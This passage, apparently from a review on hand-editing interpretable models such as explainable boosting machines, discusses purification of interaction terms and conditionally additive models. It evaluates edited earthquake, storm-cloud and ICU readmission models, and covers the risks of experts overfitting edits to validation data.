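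The penalty may also conflict with the goal of exposing bias. When two features are strongly correlated, it encourages the model to use one and neglect the other. An editor then has only one curve to change, but if the neglected feature is race, its plot will be flat, as in Chang and colleagues' sparse model. Siems and colleagues recommend studying the penalty's effect on fairness.

### Effects inside the heat maps

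An interaction term can also contain a feature's effect, even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a model has flat curves for asthma and age, and a heat map that gives −0.4 to older patients with asthma and 0 to everyone else. Asthma lowers the score on average, but its curve doesn't show this.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, solve this by moving everything that a single feature can explain out of the heat map. They call this purification, and it works as follows:

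1. Calculate the average of each row of the heat map, weighted by how common each cell is.
2. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the matching value on the feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other feature's curve.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each curve into the constant.

Each step subtracts a number in one place and adds it in another, so the predictions stay exactly the same. If all the cells are equally common, one pass is enough. Otherwise it takes a few more, and the amount left to move provably shrinks by at least half with each pass.

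In the example, with equal numbers in each group, the constant changes by −0.1. The asthma curve becomes −0.1 for patients with asthma and +0.1 for the others, and the age curve becomes −0.1 for older patients and +0.1 for younger ones. The heat map now contains only +0.1 and −0.1 in a chequered pattern. The table shows what happens if someone then deletes the asthma curve, or both the curve and the heat map:

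| Patient | Original score | Asthma curve deleted without purifying | Asthma curve deleted after purifying | Asthma curve and heat map deleted after purifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no asthma | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Older, no asthma | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Younger, asthma | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Older, asthma | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Without purification, deleting the flat asthma curve has no effect. After purification, the same edit removes asthma's average effect, and patients with and without asthma both average −0.1. Older patients with asthma still score lower than other older patients because the heat map remains. Deleting the heat map too removes asthma completely, but older patients without asthma now score −0.2 instead of their original 0. Part of the asthma effect has moved to age, much as it moved to the drug in the first example.

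Purification is still useful, because without it the result of deleting the heat map depends on how training happened to divide the effect. In the version above, deleting it gives everyone a score of 0. But a model could make exactly the same predictions with an age curve that gives −0.4 to all older patients and a heat map that adds 0.4 back for those without asthma. Deleting that heat map would leave all older patients at −0.4. Two purified models that make the same predictions will also give the same result after the same edit. That result may not be what the expert wanted, so they should look at the predictions for each group as well as the curves.

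The result also depends on the weights. If only 10% of patients had asthma, at every age, the purified age curve would put older patients 0.04 below younger ones instead of 0.2. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of weights sometimes changed the curves dramatically. Weights that match the patients the model will be used for seem sensible, though the training data may not represent those patients well.

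EBMs need less purification than some other models because the algorithm fits the curves before the heat maps. In intensive-care data, purifying an EBM did not visibly change the age curve, but it substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because that feature appeared in many interaction terms. According to Hu and colleagues, however, fitting in two stages may not produce the best model unless the curves and the heat maps are uncorrelated.

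An editor should purify the model before making a curve monotone. Lengerich and colleagues found that purified curves can be less smooth than the originals, because purification moves irregularities from the heat maps into the curves. A curve made monotone before purification may therefore no longer be monotone afterward.

### A separate curve for each condition

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which avoid heat maps. A CALM can give one feature several curves and use a simple condition to choose between them. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The paper's comparison model, an EBM with interaction terms, spreads the effect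 of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps.

To find the conditions, the algorithm first trains an accurate black-box model and measures how much each feature's effect varies from case to case. For the features whose effects vary most, it builds small decision trees that divide the cases into groups with more uniform effects. It keeps only the trees that help to reproduce the black-box model's predictions, then fits all the curves together on the original data.

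This would make some corrections much easier for an editor. An expert who distrusts the morning peak on days off could change only that curve, without working out what seven heat maps add. Because an EBM fits the curves, changing the scores by hand should be straightforward.

Editing a feature's curve still wouldn't control the feature's whole effect on the prediction, because a feature can also determine which of another feature's curves applies. In the bike model, temperature has different curves before and after 6:30 in the morning, and so does the year. Moving a case from 6 am to 7 am therefore changes the prediction by the difference on the hour curve plus a jump of between 36 and 334 rentals. The plot marks 6:30 with a dotted line and an arrow showing the jump's direction. Someone who wants predictions never to fall as a feature rises has to make all of that feature's curves increasing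 and check that every arrow points up.

In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour correctly with CALM plots and 34% with an ordinary curve and heat maps. The researchers did not vary the order of the two conditions or swap the datasets between them, so practice may explain some of the difference. CALMs can also be less accurate than an EBM with interaction terms. Across 24 datasets, they did worse on 11, about as well on 12 and better on one. They never did worse than an EBM without interaction terms.

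CALMs don't solve the problem of correlated features, since the algorithm still fits all the curves together and can divide an effect among them. Retraining can also change which curves exist. When the researchers refitted their models on five overlapping parts of each dataset, all five versions had the same full set of conditions for only 71% of features. For the rest, an expert who had corrected the curve for days off might find that the retrained model no longer has that curve.

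## Whether corrected models predict better

Researchers have tested a few hand-edited models on held-out data to see whether the corrections improved their predictions. An earthquake model got worse, a storm-cloud model improved on most measures, and a hospital model stayed about the same. All three results are hard to interpret because held-out data are a poor test of many corrections.

### The trouble with held-out data

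The held-out pneumonia patients had the same kind of care as the training patients, so raising the asthma score makes the predictions for them look worse, even if it makes the model safer to use.

A small calculation shows by how much. Deleting the asthma score raises the predicted risk for an otherwise average patient with asthma from 8.2% to 10.0%. Suppose that 8.2% of such patients die with the usual care, and that 15% (a made-up figure) would die if the hospital sent them home. Log loss, a common measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a share p of the patients die and the model predicts q for all of them, its average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

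p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Prediction | Extra loss with usual care (8.2% die) | Extra loss if sent home (15% die) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% (original model) | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10.0% (asthma score deleted) | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The edit slightly raises the loss on held-out data but halves the loss for patients sent home. The hospital cares about the loss for those patients but cannot measure it.

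Some corrections don't change the held-out score at all. Chen and colleagues flattened the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve between 38 and 125. No patient in the dataset, held-out or not, has a heart rate in that range, so every measure of performance stays the same. The researchers argue that such edits can improve accuracy in the real world, and this one should if hospitals start recording normal heart rates, but they did not test it on such records.

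A serious fault can also have almost no effect on accuracy. The dip in the P/F curve is wrong only for the few patients with impaired lungs who really have a ratio near 323, so a modeller who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to correct it.

Even sound held-out data may contain too few of the patients whom an edit affects. Raising the pneumonia risk above age 100 changed the predicted outcome for two patients, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004 overall and by 7 percentage points among the 28 patients affected. With so few patients, neither figure is strong evidence about the edit. Accuracy also ignores any change that does not move a patient's predicted risk across 50%, and few pneumonia patients have a predicted risk near that threshold.

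Comparing predicted risks with actual deaths would be more informative, but it takes many more patients. In the made-up example used earlier, the edit raises the score for patients over age 100 from 0.05 to 0.45, the score for slightly younger patients. This raises the predicted risk for an otherwise average patient over 100 from 10.5% to 14.8%. A study would need about 420 patients that old to have an 80% chance of distinguishing these two rates at the usual 5% significance level. The pneumonia model's test set has about 4,260 patients, of whom perhaps 24 are over 100.

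One of the data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed, who works in finance, said that making a model's curves monotone and removing small bumps had improved its accuracy after deployment. Evidence from actual use matters most, but this is one person's recollection, without figures.

### The earthquake model after editing

Hsiao and colleagues tested their model before and after editing on the 15% of Christchurch sites they had set aside (about 1,094). Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Recall, the share of actual cases that the model finds, hardly changed (0.70 before, 0.71 after).

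The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. Of those 109, 78 were sites where the ground had not moved but the edited model predicted spreading.

The shallow-groundwater problem affected too few sites to account for all this. But the engineers had replaced three whole curves, for groundwater, shaking and distance to the nearest river, along with parts of three heat maps. The original shaking curve peaked at 0.46 g (46% of the acceleration due to gravity) and turned strongly negative above 0.51 g, while the new one rises throughout. In this earthquake, the most strongly shaken sites seem to have spread less often than expected from physics. The held-out sites share that pattern because they come from the same city and earthquake.

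The edit turned a correct prediction into a wrong one at a site 90 metres from a river, where the shaking reached 0.52 g but the ground did not spread. The heat map for distance and shaking subtracted 3.7 from the site's score before the edit and added 3.2 after it. Hsiao and colleagues again suspect a missing factor such as soil type, and argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason.

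They may be correct, but one could use the same argument to excuse almost any loss of accuracy on held-out data. A better test would be to run both models on a different earthquake in a place with different soil. If the edited model predicted better there, its loss of accuracy in Christchurch would matter much less. Hsiao and colleagues tested only on Christchurch and did not compare their edits with a retrained or constrained model.

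### The storm-cloud model

To find the domes of cloud called overshooting tops, Mitchell and colleagues gave their EBM three features for every 2-kilometre pixel of a satellite image:

- **Brightness** is the amount of sunlight the cloud reflects, averaged over a block of 9 by 9 smaller pixels to blur out the texture.
- **Texture** measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, because overshooting tops look bumpy and the cloud around them looks flat. The researchers set it to zero where the cloud top was warmer than 250 K.
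- **Temperature** comes from infrared images and stands in for height, since higher cloud tops are usually colder.

To measure texture, they sorted the pixels into 256 grey levels and calculated, for each small tile of the image,

contrast = sum over all i and j of p(i, j) × (i − j)²

where p(i, j) is the share of adjacent pixel pairs with grey levels i and j. A smooth grey tile has a contrast near zero, and a tile with bright and dark pixels side by side has a high one.

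The training labels for convection covered far more than the overshooting tops, so the researchers hoped to narrow the model's target by editing two of its curves.

The brightness curve had a spike at low values. The team found from the training images that the spike came from small, low clouds and other dark areas, although they had first thought the model had learned to recognise the shadows of overshooting tops. They flattened the spike to the lowest score nearby. The texture curve had given a positive score to every non-zero texture. The team stretched the curve and moved it down, so slight texture now lowers the score and strong texture raises it more than before. They did not change the three heat maps.

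The test was cleaner than most because the team trained the model on images from the summers of 2021 and 2022, checked their edits on images from 2023, and tested the result on images from 2024. They found that very fine adjustments made the model worse, so they tried to keep the edits general and based them first on the training images.

| | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14,959 | 30,755 |
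| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Misses | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| Correct rejections | 10,500,378 | 10,481,845 |
| Recall | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.119 | 0.216 |

The Heidke skill score compares a forecast with random guessing. It is 0 for a forecast no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The edited model scores much higher on this measure and finds twice as much convection, with slightly lower precision. Its accuracy fell from 98.02% to 98.00%, but a model that never flagged anything would have scored 98.01%, because only 2% of the pixels have a convection label.

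The gain may come mainly from flagging more pixels. The edited model flagged 34,329 more than the original, and 46% of the additional ones were convection, compared with the 2% average. The original model flags a pixel only if its predicted probability is at least 50%. If these probabilities are accurate, pixels just below the threshold are convection a little less than half the time, so lowering the threshold would have added many hits at about the same rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that raising an EBM's constant is equivalent to lowering the threshold.

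Mitchell and colleagues' edits lower the score for slight texture, so they are not simply a shift of that kind, and they may have improved the model's ranking of pixels too. An easy check would be to lower the original model's threshold until it also flags 63,179 pixels, then count the hits. If it had clearly fewer than 30,755, some of the edited model's extra hits would be due to better ranking. Mitchell and colleagues report results for the unedited model only at the 50% threshold, and they did not test a retrained model.

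A second problem is that the labels mark convection, while the team wanted to detect overshooting tops. If 100 pixels are labeled as convection and 30 of them are overshooting tops, a perfect detector of tops would score 30 hits and 70 misses against these labels. Higher recall is therefore not evidence that the model finds tops better, since the model could have become a broader detector of convection.

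Precision should be more useful, because every overshooting top lies within convection and a perfect detector would raise hardly any false alarms. Precision fell, which counts slightly against the edits. However, the labels are often misaligned with the clouds. In an image from 17 June 2024, the edited model found the tops in the centre, but most of its detections there count as false alarms.

The researchers consider these figures a poor way to judge the model and also looked at individual images. In one from 5 June 2024, both versions found five clear tops. The edited version also found three possible ones and made two obvious mistakes.

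In another image, the edited model confused overshooting tops with other cold, bright, high-contrast parts of the cloud. Editing could not fix this fault. Mitchell and colleagues say that weakening the temperature or texture curve would only make the model miss more real tops. They suggest adding the height of the tropopause (the boundary that these clouds break through) as a feature, which would mean retraining. They also want a large set of images with overshooting tops labelled by hand. Without one, it is unclear whether the edits helped with their intended task.

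### The readmission model

Hegselmann and colleagues had labels for the outcome they wanted to predict, so their results are easier to interpret. They built a model to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Their data covered 15,589 stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany between 2006 and 2019, and 5.7% of the stays were followed by one of these outcomes.

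They derived 1,423 features, such as the lowest heart rate in the last four hours, from 169 variables. No one could check that many curves, so they used an automatic procedure to select the most important ones. They kept 80, the number that gave the best PR-AUC on a validation set, and then used the same procedure to add five heat maps.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 functions in four hours. They found problems with 33 and removed 18 (all five heat maps and 13 of the curves). Ten of the 18 were impossible to interpret, six reflected quirks in how the hospital produced its data, and six contradicted medical knowledge. Some had more than one of these problems.

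Five of the 13 curves came from partial thromboplastin time, a test of how quickly blood clots. One of them assigned a lower risk to patients whose highest result in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised this as a side effect of how the hospital used to test heart-surgery patients. The procedure had changed in 2019, which made all five curves obsolete.

Held-out data could expose this fault. The researchers had reserved the two most recent years for validation and the final test, so the test patients should have had the new procedure. If the obsolete curves made predictions much worse, removing them should have raised the score.

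| Model | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 selected curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and 5 heat maps | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| Final model, 67 curves | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting (not readable as curves) | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.665 ± 0.036 |

The researchers treated PR-AUC as the main measure because readmissions are rare. A random ranking would get a PR-AUC of about 0.06, so all these models are weak predictors.

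Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on held-out data. The edited model did score higher than the 85-function model, by 0.006 in PR-AUC and 0.034 in ROC-AUC. But the 80-curve model they had before adding the heat maps beat the 85-function model by more, 0.017 in PR-AUC and 0.035 in ROC-AUC. An EBM fits its heat maps after its curves, so deleting the heat maps should roughly restore that earlier model. Deleting the 13 curves then lowered PR-AUC by 0.011 and ROC-AUC by 0.001. The whole gain therefore seems to come from removing the heat maps, and removing the curves may have made predictions slightly worse.

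That drop in performance is well within the margin of error. The ± figures are standard deviations over five time-based splits of the data, and most are around 0.02. Comparing the two models split by split could reveal a smaller difference, but the published figures don't include this. The safest conclusion is that the physicians removed 13 questionable curves, five of them certainly out of date, with little harm to the predictions. The final model also did about as well as gradient boosting, which used all 1,423 features.

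The inspection does deserve some credit for the heat maps, which the physicians rejected because they couldn't work out what the maps meant. The automatic procedure had added them because they performed well on the validation data, but they made the model worse on the later patients. A modeller who relied on scores alone could have discovered the mistake only from the final test results, which would then no longer be an independent test.

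The researchers also tested their approach on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. The EBM had a PR-AUC of 0.221 and a ROC-AUC of 0.760 there, close to gradient boosting at 0.232 and 0.772. However, they retrained both models on the Boston data. The EBM used the features kept after the inspection, except one they could not reproduce, and learned new curves for them. The test shows that this list of features works in another hospital, but it does not show whether the edited Münster model would. The researchers also did not train a Boston model with the 13 rejected curves included, so we cannot tell whether leaving them out helped.

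### The missing comparison with retraining

No published study seems to have applied both a direct edit and retraining to the same fault in a GAM, which is the comparison someone deciding how to correct a model would want. The earthquake and storm-cloud studies compare an edited model with the unedited one. Most tests of constraints, such as the load forecasts in extreme heat, compare a constrained model with one built without expert input.

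A few studies come close to comparing hand-edited models with retrained ones. The readmission study includes both a model with deleted curves and a model retrained without those features, but the first predicts for patients in Münster and the second for patients in Boston. Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that retraining with filled-in heart rates would match their hand-edited curve, but they did not test this. In the CoExplain experiment, people who used the retraining tool produced more accurate models than people who edited by hand. However, both groups worked with decision rules, where choosing a good cut-off is much of the task, and the tool combined retraining with the user's own edits.

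The nearest numerical comparison comes from image recognition. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert a trained neural network into a model that people can partly read, in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They choose a list of concepts, such as stripes or snow. For each one, they collect images with and without it and find the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates the two groups. The model scores a new image on every concept, and its prediction is a weighted sum of these scores.

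A user can see the weights and delete a misleading one. For example, photographs of wine glasses often include a dining table, so a model might treat a table as evidence of a glass. In tests that included a study with 30 users, deleting misleading concepts improved accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning (further training) on images from the setting where the model would be used.

Half the gain from fine-tuning is a good result for an edit that needs no new images. But the fine-tuned model had learned from images of the new setting, which the people editing did not have, so the comparison partly reflects that difference in data. Where such data exist, retraining on them will probably predict better, but they don't exist in the pneumonia case. Each concept also has just one weight, so deleting a concept is like deleting a whole curve, and the result is weak evidence about reshaping part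 of a curve.

A fair experiment would give both methods the same information and test them on data without the fault. One way to do this is to plant the fault deliberately:

1. Take a large set of hospital records in which nearly every patient has a measured heart rate, and set aside a third of them as a clean test set.
2. In the remaining records, replace every heart rate between 38 and 125 with zero, as in the pneumonia data, and train an EBM on them.
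3. Recruit several pairs of physicians and modellers, and assign each pair at random to edit the curve directly, to change the features or settings and retrain, or to state a constraint and refit. All pairs get the same model, faulty records and amount of time, and none sees the test set.
4. Measure log loss on the clean test set, separately for patients with normal heart rates and for everyone else.
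5. Include the uncorrected model and a model trained on the clean records, to show how much of the damage each method repaired.

Each method needs several pairs because the result will depend on who does the correcting. The second measurement in step 4 would also show whether retraining harms predictions for patients the fault had not affected.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with other faults. They could remove most of the patients in one age range, so that chance produces a dip, or use simulated patients whose treatment hides a real danger. If the reasoning about asthma and the correlated drug is right, refitting should do better on the chance dip and direct edits should do better on the hidden danger. Some models should also contain a correct curve that looks odd, to show how often each method leads people to spoil it.

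Researchers could also use a natural fault in the Münster records instead of planting one. They could train a model on patients from before 2019, have teams correct the clotting-test curves in different ways, and compare the corrected models on patients tested with the new procedure. Those data include about 64 readmissions or deaths a year, so the researchers would probably need several years of later patients, or several hospitals that made the same change.

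## Whether the model ends up fitted to the expert

Two of the seven data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed worried that hand editing would replace what a model learns from data with whatever the editor believes. This can happen when an expert mistakes noise in the curve for something they already knew, keeps trying edits until a validation score rises, or imposes a belief or value that other experts don't share. Each case calls for different precautions. For example, a fresh test set can show that an edit raised the validation score only by chance, but it can't resolve a disagreement about values.

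### Mistaking the curve for prior knowledge

An expert's opinion is useful because it adds something that the training data lack. But if the expert forms that opinion by looking at the model's curve, part of it comes from those same data, and a system that treats it as new evidence counts the data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) call this "double use of data" in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

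A single score on a curve is enough to show the effect. Suppose that before seeing any data, a modeller expects the score to be about 0, with a variance of 0.16. The data alone suggest 0.8, also with a variance of 0.16. The standard way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

(0/0.16 + 0.8/0.16) / (1/0.16 + 1/0.16) = 0.40

The modeller now shows the 0.8 to an expert, who has no opinion of their own and says it sounds right. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, treat an expert's estimate as one more observation with its own variance. If that variance is also 0.16, the three numbers have equal weight and the new estimate is (0 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53.

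| | Estimate | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation and data | 0.40 | 0.080 | −0.15 to 0.95 |
| With the expert's echo added | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.08 to 0.99 |

The expert added no information, yet the estimate rose by a third and its range no longer includes zero. The same change would have been right if the expert had known from other patients that the score is about 0.8. The expert enters the same number either way, so the system can't distinguish the two cases unless it accounts for what the expert saw.

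The 2017 paper proposes a correction. It assumes that users combine their own knowledge with the displayed estimate as probability theory prescribes, and then works backwards. If the machine shows a probability p and the user answers q, the user's own contribution is the ratio of the two odds:

[q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

A ratio of 1 means that the user added nothing. In the paper's experiment, people judged which words in reviews of kitchen products help to predict the star rating. The machine gave "best" a probability of 0.89, and people who saw this answered 0.90 on average. The ratio of the odds is 1.1, so they added almost nothing, but a system that took 0.90 as independent evidence would raise its estimate to about 0.99. For "good", the machine's estimate was 0.26 and the average answer was 0.71, a ratio of about 7. People knew something about this word that the machine had not learned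 from its 500 training reviews.

The experiment had 48 participants, all students or researchers, and the analysis included the answers of 45. Each person rated 70 words and phrases with sliders, which started at zero for 23 people and at the machine's estimates for the other 22. The table gives the average squared error in predicting the ratings of 4,649 other reviews.

| How the system used the answers | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the machine's estimates |
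|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| At face value | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Corrected for echoes | – | 1.705 |

The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people it applied to, and increased the average benefit of their answers by 43%. But even without it, people who had seen the machine's estimates helped about as much as people who had not. In this experiment, using the data twice lost some of the benefit of people's knowledge but did no net harm. The comparison is imperfect because a slider that starts at zero may pull answers down. Nearly everyone knows what "disappointed" means in a review, whereas an expert looking at an unfamiliar laboratory value has less to add, so more of the expert's answer may just repeat the machine's estimate.

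A direct edit doesn't average the expert's opinion with the data, so approving a curve leaves its scores unchanged. But the expert may exaggerate a pattern because the plot suggested it, or keep a chance bump because someone has thought of a reason for it. Hegselmann and colleagues saw signs of this when their team inspected the readmission model. Team members tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and they trusted the algorithm to have found something real more when a curve was harder to interpret. The team kept the age curve in the model, although its peak at 60 had no obvious explanation.

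### Editing until the score rises

GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance after every edit. This helps users notice mistakes, but it also lets them keep any edit that improves the score. Once a user reacts to validation results, "the validation set is effectively only another training dataset", as Daee and colleagues put it.

Suppose that an expert tries several edits, none of which makes any real difference to accuracy. Each still raises or lowers the validation score a little by chance. If these chance effects are independent and normally distributed, the best edit will on average look better than no edit by the following amounts:

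| Useless edits tried | Apparent gain of the best one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Suppose there are 5,000 validation patients and each edit changes the prediction for 50 of them, with an even chance of making each one right or wrong. The net number of predictions corrected has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. The best of 20 useless edits will therefore seem to correct a net of about 13 predictions, a gain of 0.26 percentage points in accuracy.

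Keeping every edit that raises the score will mislead the expert much more. The expert will keep about ten of the 20 edits. If these affect different patients, together they will seem to correct about 56 predictions and raise accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but the expected gain on new patients is zero.

GAM Changer can calculate performance for the selected bins alone. This makes the effects of small edits visible, but it is also where chance matters most, because those bins may contain very few cases. The medical edits don't seem to have had this problem. Wang's team gave a clinical reason for each change and accepted a slight loss of accuracy when they raised the risk above age 100.

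### When experts disagree

The practice model in Wang's study included a curve for the debt-to-income ratio, the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt. The predicted chance of repayment rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, stayed level, then fell between 8 and 40%. One suggested task was to raise the scores at the low end.

Five of the seven data scientists said that the low scores there made sense, since people with hardly any debt may have little experience of borrowing. They still disagreed about what to do:

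- One raised the scores to match the level stretch, arguing that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience.
- Another also raised them, but out of a sense of fairness, because a model should not "punish people with no debt".
- A third kept the low scores but smoothed small bumps in the curve, which he or she put down to overfitting.
- A fourth was uncomfortable with raising the scores and would have asked finance experts first.

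The argument about open accounts is factual, and it seems to support refitting more than a direct edit. If the number of accounts is already in the model, training fitted its curve together with the debt-to-income curve. Raising the debt-to-income scores by hand won't shift any of the effect to the accounts curve. The wish not to punish people without debt is a value, so repayment data couldn't show that it is wrong, though they could show what it costs the lender.

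Experts can also agree on a standard and still find it hard to apply. Hegselmann's team settled on four possible problems before looking at any curves, and decided to remove a curve if a problem was clearly present and affected many patients. Most curves had at least a partial problem. The team judged that 13 curves contradicted medical knowledge, but removed only six of them. The researchers call their rule vague and expect that another team would often decide differently. They couldn't measure this because the three members discussed each curve and decided together.

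### Which of these risks retraining shares

Retraining gives even more chances to choose a model that scored well on validation by luck, because a computer can try hundreds of settings overnight. Models with similar settings make similar predictions, so trying 100 of them leaves less room for luck than trying 100 independent edits, but the problem is the same. For example, an automatic procedure chose the readmission model's harmful heat maps for their validation scores, without any expert involvement.

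A modeller can also impose a belief or value by retraining. The data scientist who kept only models with the expected trends did this, and so did the compliance team that decided which features a lender's model could use. Retraining can also use the same data twice. Suppose a modeller sees a curve that mostly rises, decides that it should rise throughout, and refits the model under that constraint. If the idea came from the plot, the constraint partly reflects the training data, although it looks like independent knowledge.

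The need to fit the data still limits how far a modeller can go by retraining, though only weakly where there are few cases.

### When experts are right against the data

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, developed a way to find where experts and data disagree. An algorithm first learns simple rules from the data, each picking out a group of patients, such as those under 10 with a breathing rate below 30. Clinicians then judge whether each group has a higher or lower risk than patients in general. The researchers rank the groups twice, once by the clinicians' judgments and once by what happened to the patients, and examine the rules where the two ranks differ most.

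In the original study, 15 clinicians assessed 126 rules for predicting deaths in intensive care. Some large disagreements pointed to faults in the data, including a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder (whether the patient had a breathing tube). In other cases the clinicians were probably wrong. On two of the rules with the largest disagreements, they appeared to overestimate old people's risk of death. This casts some doubt on the pneumonia edit that raised the risk for patients over 100, but the evidence isn't strong, because doctors may admit only the fitter of their very old patients to intensive care.

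Two later studies tested whether such judgments improve predictions. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, predicted when children on a ventilator could come off it. They surveyed doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, who took a median of 20 minutes to rate all the rules. The survey described the children in each group but not their outcomes. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, used readings from bedside monitors to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure or blood oxygen. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

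| Study | Experts and rules | Same hospital | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitale and colleagues | 25 clinicians rated 46 rules | ROC-AUC 0.817 without experts, 0.814 with | 0.791 without, 0.799 with |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 3 clinicians scored 389 rules, and 15 refined the remaining 180 | F1 0.52 before the experts, 0.56 after | 0.46 to 0.48 for a random forest, 0.53 for the final rules |

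In the ventilator study, the researchers divided each difference in rank by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so a disagreement counted for more when the clinicians agreed with one another. They then built seven models, one that shrank the disputed rules and six that removed between one and 11 of them. They had no separate data for choosing among the seven, and the table shows the best. But all seven beat the original model at the second hospital, by an average of 0.005, so the gain does not come only from choosing the best model. The researchers acknowledge that it is too small to matter much in practice.

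Removing a single rule produced most of the gain. The rule described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than usual. In the training data, none of these children came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, but the clinicians thought their chances were better than average. The success rate was 20% in the test data from the same hospital and 40% at the other hospital. The clinicians were right to doubt the 0% rate in the training data, but possibly for a bad reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that "12 hours" made them think of a child who was already well enough to come off the ventilator, when most children need several days.

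The monitor study reports a larger gain, but that gain is harder to attribute to the experts. The team also used the test patients from the same hospital to tune the original model. At the other hospital, they compared the final rules with a random forest, not with the 389 rules the experts started from, so the difference includes the effect of turning the forest into rules and automatically discarding most of them. The final system also gave less notice, a median of 20 minutes before an event compared with 30 to 40 for the random forest at the same two settings.

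This study's policy for removing rules would not have caught the asthma problem. A rule had to get the lowest plausibility score and also be among the least accurate third. A pattern that predicts well in the records but would be dangerous to act on passes that test. (The policy can account for at most 130 of the 209 rules removed. The researchers also excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell.)

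Companies that forecast sales have much more experience with people overruling models. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust the computer's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

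Later evidence is less favourable to the planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They also found little sign that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

A planner changes one forecast at a time and soon learns how it turned out, whereas an edited curve affects every future case and its editor may never get such feedback. Even so, the forecasting studies suggest that an edit deserves more trust when the expert can name specific information that the model lacks. The doctors in the pneumonia project could do this for asthma, because the model lacked information about how quickly those patients had received care. Someone who smooths out a small bump because it looks untidy is more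 like the planners who made small adjustments.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection against double use of data is to ask experts what they expect before showing them the curves. For each feature, they could write down which way the risk should go, roughly how strongly, and at what values it should change. The ventilator survey suggests that this needn't take long. If a later edit matches what the expert wrote, the idea for it can't have come from the plot.

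But people find some faults only by looking at the curves. Nobody on the readmission team could have predicted the curve for the clotting test, which became obsolete when the hospital changed its procedure. A written expectation can also be wrong. For the sepsis model, experts would probably have said that the safest breathing rate is the textbook norm, but Wang's team decided that the norm was the problem. A mismatch between expectation and curve is therefore a reason to investigate rather than to automatically trust the expectation.

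Asking several experts reduces individual mistakes but not shared ones. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k raters has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With a correlation of 0.5, three raters reduce the variance by a third and 15 reduce it by 47%, but no number of raters can reduce it by more than half. Weighting by agreement, as in the ventilator study, gives the most influence to opinions that everyone shares, and Digitale and colleagues warn that this doesn't help if everyone shares a bias. Raters should also answer separately before discussing anything. Otherwise, as with the readmission team, nobody can tell how much they would have agreed.

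Keeping some data unseen during editing guards against making edits just to raise the score. Mitchell and colleagues advise making the first round of edits on training data and only then checking the validation set, so that it remains unseen until then. This works when the test data match the intended use, which they don't in the asthma case.

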